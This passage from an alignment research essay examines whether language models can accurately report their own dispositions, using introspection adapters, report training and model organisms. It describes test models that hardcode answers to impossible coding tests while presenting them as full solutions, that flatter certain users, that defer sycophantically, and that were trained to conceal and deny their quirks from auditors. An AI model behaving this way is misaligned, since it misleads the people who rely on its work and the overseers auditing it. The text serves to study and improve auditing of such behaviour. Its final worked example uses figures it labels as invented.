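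A list of numbers doesn't describe the student's preference, so this could be an ideal test of self-reports if researchers measured the preference separately from the report. Tang and colleagues use prompts about preferences and record the probability that the model's next word is the animal's name. They also check arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts to make sure the name hasn't become more likely everywhere. But the prompt that measures the preference would also elicit a self-report. If a model's answer to "What is your favorite animal?" counts as both its behavior and its report, the report will always look accurate.

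The answer to such a question can also leave out part of what a model has learned. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to give teachers their preference. The teachers were about equally biased whether the documents stated the preference at the start or at the end, but students acquired much less of it from the teachers whose documents stated it at the start. The two groups of teachers had therefore learned different things, even though they seemed almost identical when asked about animals.

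Experimenters who use subliminal learning to test self-reports need a separate measure of behavior. They could count how often a student puts the teacher's favorite animal in its stories when the prompt doesn't mention animals, then ask the student for its own favorite in a new conversation. Misalignment would be a better trait to transfer, and other researchers have begun to study whether it spreads this way. Experimenters could then compare the student's self-ratings with how often it gives harmful answers, as they do for other misaligned models.

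## Dispositions present before the model was trained to report

When an auditor asks a deployed model about its native dispositions, those dispositions were present before anyone trained the model to report. Most tests of introspection adapters use the opposite order. Researchers train the adapter on model organisms built from an ordinary Llama model, then attach it to another copy of Llama with a new disposition. Order is separate from the acquisition route, because experimenters could install the same disposition by the same route before or after they train the reporter.

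The order could matter because the adapter learns to describe how each organism differs from the model they were all trained from. If that model already defers to users, every organism defers too, and "I give in to users" is never the correct answer in training, so the adapter could learn to ignore the deference.

### Reversing the order

Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench models. One gives uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. The other hardcodes the answers to tests when a coding problem is impossible, then presents the result as a full solution. Both had learned their behavior from transcripts, and neither ever reported it when asked directly.

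The researchers used each AuditBench model as a new starting point. They fine-tuned copies of it to play harmful roles or to have backdoors, and trained an adapter to describe these additions. Every copy also had the AuditBench behavior, but they never trained the adapter to describe it. Finally, they attached the adapter to the original AuditBench model, without these additions.

| Order of training | Report rates for the two behaviors |
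|---|---|
| Adapter trained first, behavior added later | 22% and 26% |
| Behavior present throughout adapter training | 8% and 10% |
| No adapter | 0% |

The researchers were surprised that the adapters did not learn to ignore the existing behavior completely. But the report rate was less than half as high when the behavior was present from the start.

Two behaviors are enough to show that an adapter can reveal a disposition that was present throughout the adapter's training, but too few to estimate how much this order usually reduces accuracy. Both behaviors also came from transcripts and appear only in unusual circumstances, which could affect the result. A model that flatters everyone might report its flattery more or less often.

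The 0% is also the wrong baseline for the adapters, because it comes from models without an adapter. An adapter might sometimes produce self-reports of hardcoding tests or flattering people even in an ordinary Llama model. Attaching the same adapters to the original Llama could show whether this happens.

The rates may also have been lower because the adapter had previously been used only on models with additional fine-tuning. The model in the reversed test had none, so its lower rates could reflect this difference as well as the adapter's prior exposure to the behavior. Experimenters could separate the two effects by fine-tuning the AuditBench model on ordinary conversations before attaching the adapter. If the report rate rose, the lack of additional fine-tuning would explain part of the drop.

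The same problem affects reports about the unmodified Llama. Shenoy and colleagues found that many of the behaviors it reported with an adapter were hallucinations drawn from the adapter's training set. The adapter had learned to always describe an added behavior, so it described one even when there was none. The correct answers in its training included tidal pools and deliberate spelling errors, but never Llama's real tendencies.

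### From artificial preferences to native ones

Plunkett and colleagues got a more encouraging result with native preferences. In their experiment with fictional shoppers, the weights that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned correlated at .84 and .87 with the random weights they were meant to learn.

They then trained the models to report those weights, using one example per character. The prompt asked the model to imagine making a choice and say how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The training answers were the intended weights, not the slightly different ones the model had learned. The researchers suspected that the differences reflected common sense, such as a preference for larger condos, and did not want to train the models merely to report common sense.

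To test reports of installed preferences, they trained on half of the characters and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. For native preferences, they trained on all 100 characters and tested on 100 new ones, each choosing a new kind of product. They estimated the native weights by using logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted the model's 100 choices for each character. The table gives the correlation between reported weights and the weights the models used.

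| Preferences | Model | Before report training | After report training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | GPT-4o | .54 | .74 |
| Installed | GPT-4o-mini | .50 | .75 |
| Native | GPT-4o | .46 | .71 |
| Native | GPT-4o-mini | .40 | .70 |

The gain was at least as large for native preferences as for installed ones. For comparison, the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about .80, according to Plunkett and colleagues.

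The form of the question may explain why models reported native dispositions better here than in the adapter experiment. Plunkett and colleagues named the character and the product, so there was no ambiguity about whether to report a native preference or an installed one. Shenoy and colleagues asked general questions about unusual behavior, and in training the right answer was always the behavior they had added. Auditors might therefore get better reports by asking about particular dispositions, though this would help only with dispositions they had thought of.

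The improvement might also have come from practice with the scale from −100 to +100 rather than from self-knowledge. Learning to use the scale properly would make even common-sense guesses more accurate. Scoring GPT-4o's reports against GPT-4o-mini's native weights would help test this. If the reports matched those weights almost as well as they matched GPT-4o's own, they would mostly reflect what both models expect of a character. The study also trained and tested only one kind of disposition, how a model weighs attributes when making a choice.

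*The Quine Test* (2026) gives another reason for caution about native preferences. Models wrote descriptions of themselves, and a second model used each description to answer 110 forced-choice questions as the first model would. Across ten models, native self-descriptions of up to 2,000 words did not, on average, help the second model match the first model's choices. One model had preferences installed by an explicit written policy, and its self-description worked almost as well as the policy itself. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because a policy already written down is easy to put into words, and this success may be another case of recall.

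### Accurate reports can appear late

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeated the installed-preference experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It tracked how the reports changed as the models learned to choose, but it did not train the models to report or retest the transfer to native preferences.

Models of all sizes learned the choices well, with correlations of about .9 between their preferences and the intended ones. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report them. In a better-tuned version of that model, the choices already correlated with the intended preferences at .82 after 1,000 training steps, but its reports correlated with its choices at only .25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to .92 and .83. A researcher who tested the model at step 1,000 would have concluded that it had the disposition and couldn't report it.

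Before any fine-tuning, every model except the smallest reported its preferences more accurately than chance, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. Fine-tuning then changed the choices. The early reports after this change may have been inaccurate because they still described the old, common-sense preferences. Comparing those reports with the original model's choices would test this explanation. The explanation might not cover the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, whose reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

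The delay may depend on where the model stores its preferences. The researchers removed the adapter's layers in sequence and found that, of the model's 64 layers, the accurate version relied on ones five or six places earlier than the inaccurate version did. They then froze some layers of the 14-billion-parameter model and trained the rest. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers gave much more accurate reports than training all of them, while training only later layers gave reports that were unrelated to its choices or opposite to them. The part of the model that produces self-reports may be able to use only information stored in early enough layers.

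If the same is true of native dispositions, a model's ability to report one could depend on where ordinary training stored it. The delay didn't always occur. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, reports either improved together with the choices or stayed poor. When the researchers let the large Qwen model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout.

### How report training changes behavior

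Report training adjusts the same network that produces the behavior, so it can change the disposition it is supposed to reveal. Blandfort and Pawar used yes-or-no questions in 151 categories to measure how much more often a model affirmed a behavior when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". For example, a model might say "yes" both when asked whether it likes taking risks and when asked whether it avoids them. This gap varies a great deal between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants is little help in predicting it.

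The researchers trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. Each training example showed a model several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the rate the researchers had measured, such as 83. They then tested the models on 40 categories of questions left out of training and measured the models' behavior again.

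| Model | Original model's predictions and its behavior | Trained model's predictions and its new behavior | Trained model's predictions and the old behavior | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

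Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model partly describes how it behaved before training, and they give Llama as the main example. Their figures clearly support this only for Qwen, whose predictions fit its old behavior better than its new behavior. Llama's behavior changed most, but its predictions fit its new behavior better. If the columns for old and new behavior were swapped by mistake, the figures would support the conclusion for Llama instead of Qwen.

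Training can also make a model easier to predict. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.41. But predictions based only on other models' behavior also improved by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical. That leaves about 0.29 that could reflect better introspection. For Llama, the gain was 0.22, and the same subtraction leaves 0.09.

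The improvement did not carry over reliably to deference. In the sycophancy test, the correlation for DeepSeek's self-reports rose from +0.06 to +0.29, but Gemma's fell from −0.11 to −0.34 and Llama's from 0 to −0.24. These negative correlations mean that Gemma and Llama tended to report more deference in the subjects where they deferred less.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict their next answer to a single prompt, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its average correlation on questions about general tendencies barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. The researchers suggest that a model computes its next answer while reading the prompt, so training only has to connect the report to that computation. A model never computes how often it gives in across hundreds of conversations, so there may be no similar computation for training to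 connect the report to.

The words used in report training might also change a model's behavior. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) fine-tuned models on what a person with a certain belief might say to a counselor. The belief persisted when the models returned to their normal assistant role, and it changed their choices on unrelated tasks. The training data were emotional reactions rather than self-reports, but training a model to say "I give in to users" could likewise make it give in more often.

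MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* proposes that changing what a model says about itself should change how it behaves, and vice versa, and treats this influence as desirable. A developer could then make a medical model less deferential by training it to say that it ignores users' suggestions. The same influence would be a problem for an experimenter, because asking the model about its deference could remove it.

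### When reports keep up with behavior

Guo and colleagues found a more favorable pattern. In their experiment with hints, the model's explanations usually matched its new behavior, even though the explanations it was trained on described its old behavior. Its explanations also matched its new behavior in 82% of such cases when the task was judging who was at fault in a personal story, and in 63% when it was refusing requests.

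This depended on a penalty that kept the models' behavior close to the original. On the questions with hints, about 86% of behavior remained the same with the penalty and 54% without it.

To test how outdated the training explanations could be, the researchers rewrote them at every step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behavior. The model's own explanations kept up with its behavior when at least 70% of the training explanations matched, but their accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. This share can't fully account for how well the model's explanations keep up. In another experiment, a higher learning rate changed the model's behavior much more and made its explanations less accurate, but they still fit the new behavior better than the old, by a wider margin than at the lower rate.

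Guo and colleagues also tested a disposition acquired during report training. They mixed in conversations rewritten to sound warmer, modeled on data from Ibrahim and colleagues, and this changed how the model responded to hints. No training explanation described the change, yet the model explained its new behavior better than a second model could after the same report training without the warm conversations. So a model can report a side effect that arises while it is learning to report.

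The contrast with Blandfort and Pawar's Qwen result may come from the difference between single answers and general tendencies. The size of the adapter could also matter. Most of Guo and colleagues' experiments trained every weight, but when they used adapters, explanations tracked changes in behavior only at rank 96 or above. The full introspection adapters that Shenoy and colleagues trained on Qwen3-14B had rank 16. These adapters still produce accurate reports, but the reports might not track changes in a disposition in the same way.

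### Measuring the behavior again

Experimenters can't assume that report training leaves behavior alone, or that reports will follow if it changes. Suppose b₀ is how often a model defers before report training, b₁ is how often it defers afterwards, and ŷ is the rate it reports. Then

ŷ − b₀ = (ŷ − b₁) + (b₁ − b₀)

The left side is the apparent error if the experimenters compare the model's report with a measurement taken before training. It combines the report's actual error with the change caused by training. If training lowers deference from 60% to 40% and the model reports 60%, the old measurement makes the report look exactly right when it is 20 points too high. If the model reports 40%, the report is correct but appears 20 points too low.

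Researchers must therefore measure the behavior again after report training, on the same model that gives the report. Guo and colleagues conclude that developers don't need to keep updating the explanations used in training, but they could show this only by measuring the trained models' behavior again. Plunkett and colleagues appear to have estimated native weights only from choices made before report training. If so, their .71 and .70 could somewhat overstate or understate how accurately the trained models described their own behavior.

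The old measurement, b₀, is still useful when the reporter is an adapter that the auditor will remove, because it describes the behavior people will encounter when they use the model without the adapter. If the adapter lowers deference from 60% to 40%, a report of 40% is accurate self-knowledge but misleads the auditor. Experimenters should measure the model with and without the adapter and give the report's error against each.

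## Making a fair comparison between routes

Measuring behavior again after report training shows how deferential each model is, but not why some models report their deference better than others. If models trained by reinforcement learning give worse self-reports than those trained on transcripts, the training route is only one possible cause, because several other things tend to change along with it.

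| What changes with the route | How it can mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the behavior | A model that rarely defers has less to report | Choose checkpoints with equal behavior rates |
| Breadth | One route teaches deference on every subject, another only on medicine | Match the rates in each type of situation |
| Triggers | The disposition is inactive when the model answers questions about itself | Test with and without the trigger, and match both rates |
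| Training against disclosure | One route's models have learned to deny the behavior | Use none, or apply each kind to every route |
| Original model | Some models describe themselves more readily | Start every route from the same model, then repeat with a second one |
| Adapter settings | The reporter works only on some settings | Use the same settings on every route, then try a second set |
| Source of the data | One route's text is more repetitive or artificial | Use the same generator, topics and share of unrelated data |
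| General damage | The model can no longer answer questions properly | Set minimum scores for knowledge and chat quality |
| Chance | One training run happens to give good reports | Train several organisms by each route |

### Matching the behavior

Szablewski and colleagues compared behavior rates on one set of prompts while adjusting the training to match the strength of the behavior across methods. They then measured the final rates on 435 other prompts. The second set matters because the checkpoint that seems to match best on the first may do so partly by luck.

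Matching the behavior can make the amounts of data very unequal. To instill a preference for Italian food, the researchers needed 1,632 transcripts but only 224 documents, although they trained on the documents at a higher learning rate. Experimenters therefore can't hold everything equal, and matching the behavior matters more for comparing self-reports because the question is how well models report the same disposition.

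In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues describe a cheap way to adjust the strength after training. They average the trained weights W₁ with the original weights W₀:

W(q) = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

With an adapter, this only requires multiplying the adapter's scaling constant α by q. On one of their models, the behavior rate was about the same at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and fell below their minimum only when q was 0.6 or less. If a model defers too often, experimenters could use this to weaken the behavior without retraining the model.

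A single behavior rate isn't enough to show what triggers a disposition or how broadly it applies. Wang and colleagues trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing a lower dose when the patient is Asian. They tested each model on pairs of questions that differed only in the patient feature, because a model that always chose the lower dose would also have a high rate on questions about Asian patients. Experimenters studying deference could similarly compare questions in which the user insists on a false answer with the same questions asked neutrally. They could measure breadth by doing this separately for arithmetic, history and medicine.

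### The Model Organism Lottery

Models that behave the same can differ in how easy they are to interpret, as Szablewski and colleagues showed in the most thorough comparison of training methods so far. They trained 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes (for example, that the oven should be set to 450°F), a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

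The researchers used six methods based on transcripts, synthetic documents and DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, was closer to ordinary training. The researchers repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training but changed or added less than 2.5% of the preference pairs so that they favored the quirk.

They then tried to discover each quirk from the model's activations on unrelated text, mostly by comparing them with the activations of the model before training. They used four tools:

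- An activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words.
- Steering, which adds the average change in activations back into the model to exaggerate its effect on the text.
- The logit lens, which translates activations into the words they most favor.
- The Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

For the first two, an investigator model that didn't know the quirk had to guess it from the results.

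The training method often made a large difference to the readings. For submarines, the logit lens placed 69% of the probability on relevant words in the OLMo model trained on unmixed transcripts, but only 3% in the integrated DPO model. Yet the integrated DPO model mentioned submarines slightly more often (in 81% of answers, compared with 75%). Models trained with integrated DPO were usually among the hardest to read, but the methods' rankings were otherwise inconsistent.

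The quirk was harder to find when the researchers generated the submarine data entirely with a language model instead of rewriting existing data. Mixing in unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues had recommended for making model organisms more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

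### Why distilled organisms were harder to read

The researchers also made 96 students by distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the answers of a model that already has the quirk. Each student and its teacher started from different original models, to rule out subliminal learning. The researchers tried to match each student's behavior to its teacher's. The activation oracle's results were as follows.

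| Organisms | Correct identifications of the quirk |
|---|---|
| Trained directly | 41.1% |
| Students of any directly trained teacher | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary organisms may be easy to read partly because their training text has an unnatural style. A student instead learns from the teacher's own answers, where the quirk appears among the teacher's usual ways of responding. If they are right, much of what the tools detect in ordinary organisms may be a trace of the training text rather than the disposition. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

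Experimenters can't assume that these students would also give worse self-reports. The students of AuditBench models described earlier confessed more often than their teachers, at least when both had started as the same model. But those teachers had also learned to conceal their quirks, and the students may not have picked up the concealment. Testing self-reports from students and teachers that had no concealment training would show whether the training route affects self-reports and activation tools in the same way.

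The most useful lesson for self-reports is that organisms with equal behavior rates may still differ in other ways. The rankings may not carry over to self-reports, because nobody asked these models about themselves. The models were also very small and had harmless quirks, and none were trained by reinforcement learning. The largest differences appeared when the tools could compare a model with its original version, a comparison that isn't available to a model answering a question about itself. On Italian food, the oracle's scores varied greatly between methods with this comparison but were roughly constant without it.

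### Adapter settings

When Kutsyk and Zieliński changed only the fine-tuning settings, the introspection adapter's hit rate on the model that inserts French phrases fell from 1.00 to 0.10, as described earlier. They compared two recipes on several organisms built from Qwen3-14B. One used adapters of rank 16 with a scaling constant of 32 on every layer, as Shenoy and colleagues had. The other used rank 64 with a constant of 256 and left out the last layers. They then retrained two organisms with the second recipe on all layers, to test whether leaving out the last layers had caused the drop. The table gives the hit rates with the introspection adapter.

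| Organism's behavior or training data | Rank 16, all layers | Rank 64, last layers left out | Rank 64, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts French phrases | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Switches to French | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| False trivia | 0.16 | 0.08 | Not tested |
| Poisoned fish recipes | 0.34 | 0.37 | Not tested |
| German cities | 0.00 | 0.33 | Not tested |

Restoring the missing layers didn't help with the French phrases, so the rank, the scaling or both must have caused the drop.

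The last three rows are harder to interpret because only the rank-64 recipe made these models generalize beyond their training data. The rank-16 versions may have barely acquired the broader disposition they were supposed to report. Using rank 16 for every route suits the introspection adapter but may prevent the side effect from appearing. For a fairer comparison, experimenters would do better to use settings that produce the side effect for every route, and to train the introspection adapter on organisms with a range of settings.

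### Concealment training and the original model

The type of concealment training can change whether an auditing method appears to help or hurt. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that after SFT concealment, tools that read or change activations raised the investigator's average success by 6.7 percentage points on document-trained models but made little difference on transcript-trained ones. After KTO concealment, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones. A study that used only SFT concealment would have found that the tools helped clearly more on document-trained models, a difference that disappears with KTO.

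The simplest solution is to leave out concealment training. If experimenters want to study models that hide their dispositions, they should apply each kind of concealment to every route. They should also report the four combinations separately, because an average could hide a difference like this one.

The choice of original model also affects self-reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained both Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 12B on false trivia answers. Without a reporter, the Qwen model never correctly reported giving false answers, while the Gemma model did so on 39% of questions. The Gemma model also misbehaved without the system prompt that the Qwen model usually needed, so part of the difference may come from the Gemma model's broader disposition. Either way, comparing transcript-trained Qwen models with reward-trained Gemma models would provide little evidence about the routes.

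### What makes an organism natural

To catch damaged organisms, Wang and colleagues propose checking each one on several measures and comparing it with the original model.

| Criterion | Measurement | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Rate with and without the trigger | High with it, low without it |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on exam-style questions | Same as the original |
| Chat quality | A judge's scores for ordinary conversations | Same as the original |
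| Natural reasoning | How often a judge can tell which model wrote a math solution | 50%, no better than chance |
| Natural activations | Share of words decoded from the change in activations that relate to the training goal | 0% |

Researchers trained models with three medical biases and found that DPO did less damage than supervised fine-tuning. On general medical questions, the DPO models' normalized accuracy was 0.10 to 0.17 higher, on a scale where 1 equals the original model's accuracy. Mixing in ordinary chat data made the models' reasoning easier to recognize in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the style of that data. One mixture raised the share of reasoning written in bullet points from 1.5% to 11.1%.

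They therefore recommend preferring DPO, not mixing in chat data without a specific reason, and averaging the trained weights with the original model's. For one model organism, averaging raised normalized medical accuracy from 0.82 to 0.97. Experimenters comparing routes can't follow the first recommendation, because replacing training on transcripts with DPO would change the route. They can average the weights on every route, but this rescales the adapters, so they should check that the reporter still works.

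Damage may make a disposition harder or easier to find. When Wang and colleagues reexamined 19 of the Lottery's organisms, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). But among their own models with a gender bias, the Jacobian lens found fewer relevant words in those with better chat quality (−0.40). Because the direction of the effect varies, experimenters can't correct for damage with a simple formula. Rejecting badly damaged organisms and reporting the scores of the rest is safer.

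Document-trained models can also be damaged in a way that looks like self-knowledge. Arcadia Alignment's note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined AuditBench's document-trained Qwen models without the PRISM-4 system prompt. The models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% had no reason to mention either, and about half of those described the model's quirk as an established fact. For example, the flattery model brought up PRISM-4's habit of praising people when asked what had inspired the author of a book.

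A lenient judge could count such text as a self-report, which would favor the document route. Experimenters can require the model to attribute the behavior to itself and check how often it describes the behavior in answers to unrelated questions.

Arcadia Alignment also found that the AuditBench model that defers to users reasoned in the correct format only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original Qwen. One of AuditBench's creators replied that they had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, in a new format, and had used Llama for their main results. Another commenter pointed out that some model organisms aren't supposed to follow instructions well. These are good reasons not to treat every drop in a benchmark score as damage, but they don't explain the unprompted descriptions of PRISM-4.

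### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose experimenters train five deferential models by each of the four routes, using a new random seed and newly generated data or prompts for each model. They start from the same original model, use the same adapter settings and don't train against disclosure. They choose checkpoints so that each model agrees with about 60% of false claims.

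For every deferential model, they train a control by the same route on data unrelated to deference. They attach an introspection adapter trained only on transcript-trained model organisms to each model and control, and collect 500 answers from each. They then subtract the control's false-positive rate, which is the share of its answers that claim deference, from the deferential model's report rate.

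| Route | Average report rate | Average false-positive rate | Difference for each of the five models, in points | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 50% | 10% | 42, 38, 43, 36, 41 | 40 |
| Synthetic documents | 57% | 14% | 45, 38, 48, 44, 40 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40% | 10% | 45, 12, 38, 20, 35 | 30 |
| Side effect | 30% | 8% | 28, 20, 25, 17, 20 | 22 |

The transfer gap for a route is the average difference for transcripts minus the average difference for that route. For the side effect, it is 40 − 22 = 18 points. Its standard error is

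SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁² and s₂² are the variances among the models on the two routes, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of models. The variances are 8.5 for transcripts and 19.5 for the side effect, so SE = √(8.5/5 + 19.5/5) = 2.4 points. With so few models, a 95% interval extends about 2.4 standard errors in each direction, or 5.6 points.

| Route | Transfer gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
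| Synthetic documents | −3 | −8 to 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | −7 to 27 |
| Side effect | 18 | 12 to 24 |

The side-effect models clearly report their deference less well. The document-trained models may report theirs slightly better than the transcript-trained ones, or there may be no difference. The result for reinforcement learning is inconclusive because its five models vary so much.

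Counting answers instead of models would hide that uncertainty. If the experimenters treated the 2,500 answers from each route's models, and the 2,500 from its controls, as independent, the interval for reinforcement learning would shrink to between 7 and 13 points. That estimate would be precise for these five models, but it wouldn't show what to expect from another five. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) makes the same point about experiments with a single training seed. The paper also reports a supervised experiment on answer formats, repeated with three seeds, in which the main effect averaged 1.09 and varied by only 0.01. The admissions of failure that Feng and colleagues studied varied greatly between reinforcement learning runs, so experimenters can't assume that every route is this stable.

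Adding models would help, especially on the route that varies most. Asking each model more questions would help little, because 500 answers already leave only about 2.6 points of sampling error in each difference. With ten models on each route and the same variances, the margin of error for reinforcement learning would be 9.8 points. Splitting the same 20 models into five trained on transcripts and 15 trained by reinforcement learning would reduce it to 7.9 points.

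Suppose the experimenters hadn't matched the behavior and had instead used a standard recipe for each route. The models trained on transcripts, documents, rewards and the side effect defer 90%, 50%, 40% and 30% of the time, respectively. Suppose also that the difference between the report rate and the false-positive rate changes by half a percentage point for every percentage point of deference.

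| Route | Rate of deference | Average difference | Apparent transfer gap | Gap at equal deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 90% | 55 | None, by definition | None, by definition |
| Synthetic documents | 50% | 38 | 17 | −3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40% | 20 | 35 | 10 |
| Side effect | 30% | 7 | 48 | 18 |

Models trained on documents report on themselves at least as well as equally deferential models trained on transcripts. Most of the apparent gap for models that became deferential as a side effect comes from their weaker deference. Without accounting for these differences in behavior, the experimenters would see self-reports get steadily worse from the most direct route to the least direct, and might conclude that indirect training was the cause.

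Dividing each result by the rate of deference wouldn't fix this, because self-reports may not increase in proportion to the behavior. It would be better to save several checkpoints from each run and compare the routes at more than one level of deference, such as 40%, 60% and 80%. Szablewski and colleagues matched behavior at only one level for each quirk, so they recommend a similar test for activation tools.

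Even the matched comparison covers only one disposition and one introspection adapter. The Lottery's rankings changed from quirk to quirk, so the same routes might rank differently for risk-taking or flattery. To draw a conclusion about the routes in general, experimenters would have to measure the gap for each of several dispositions and base their uncertainty estimate on how much it varies. They should also train the introspection adapter more than once, because any peculiarity of a single adapter would affect the results for all 20 models in the example.
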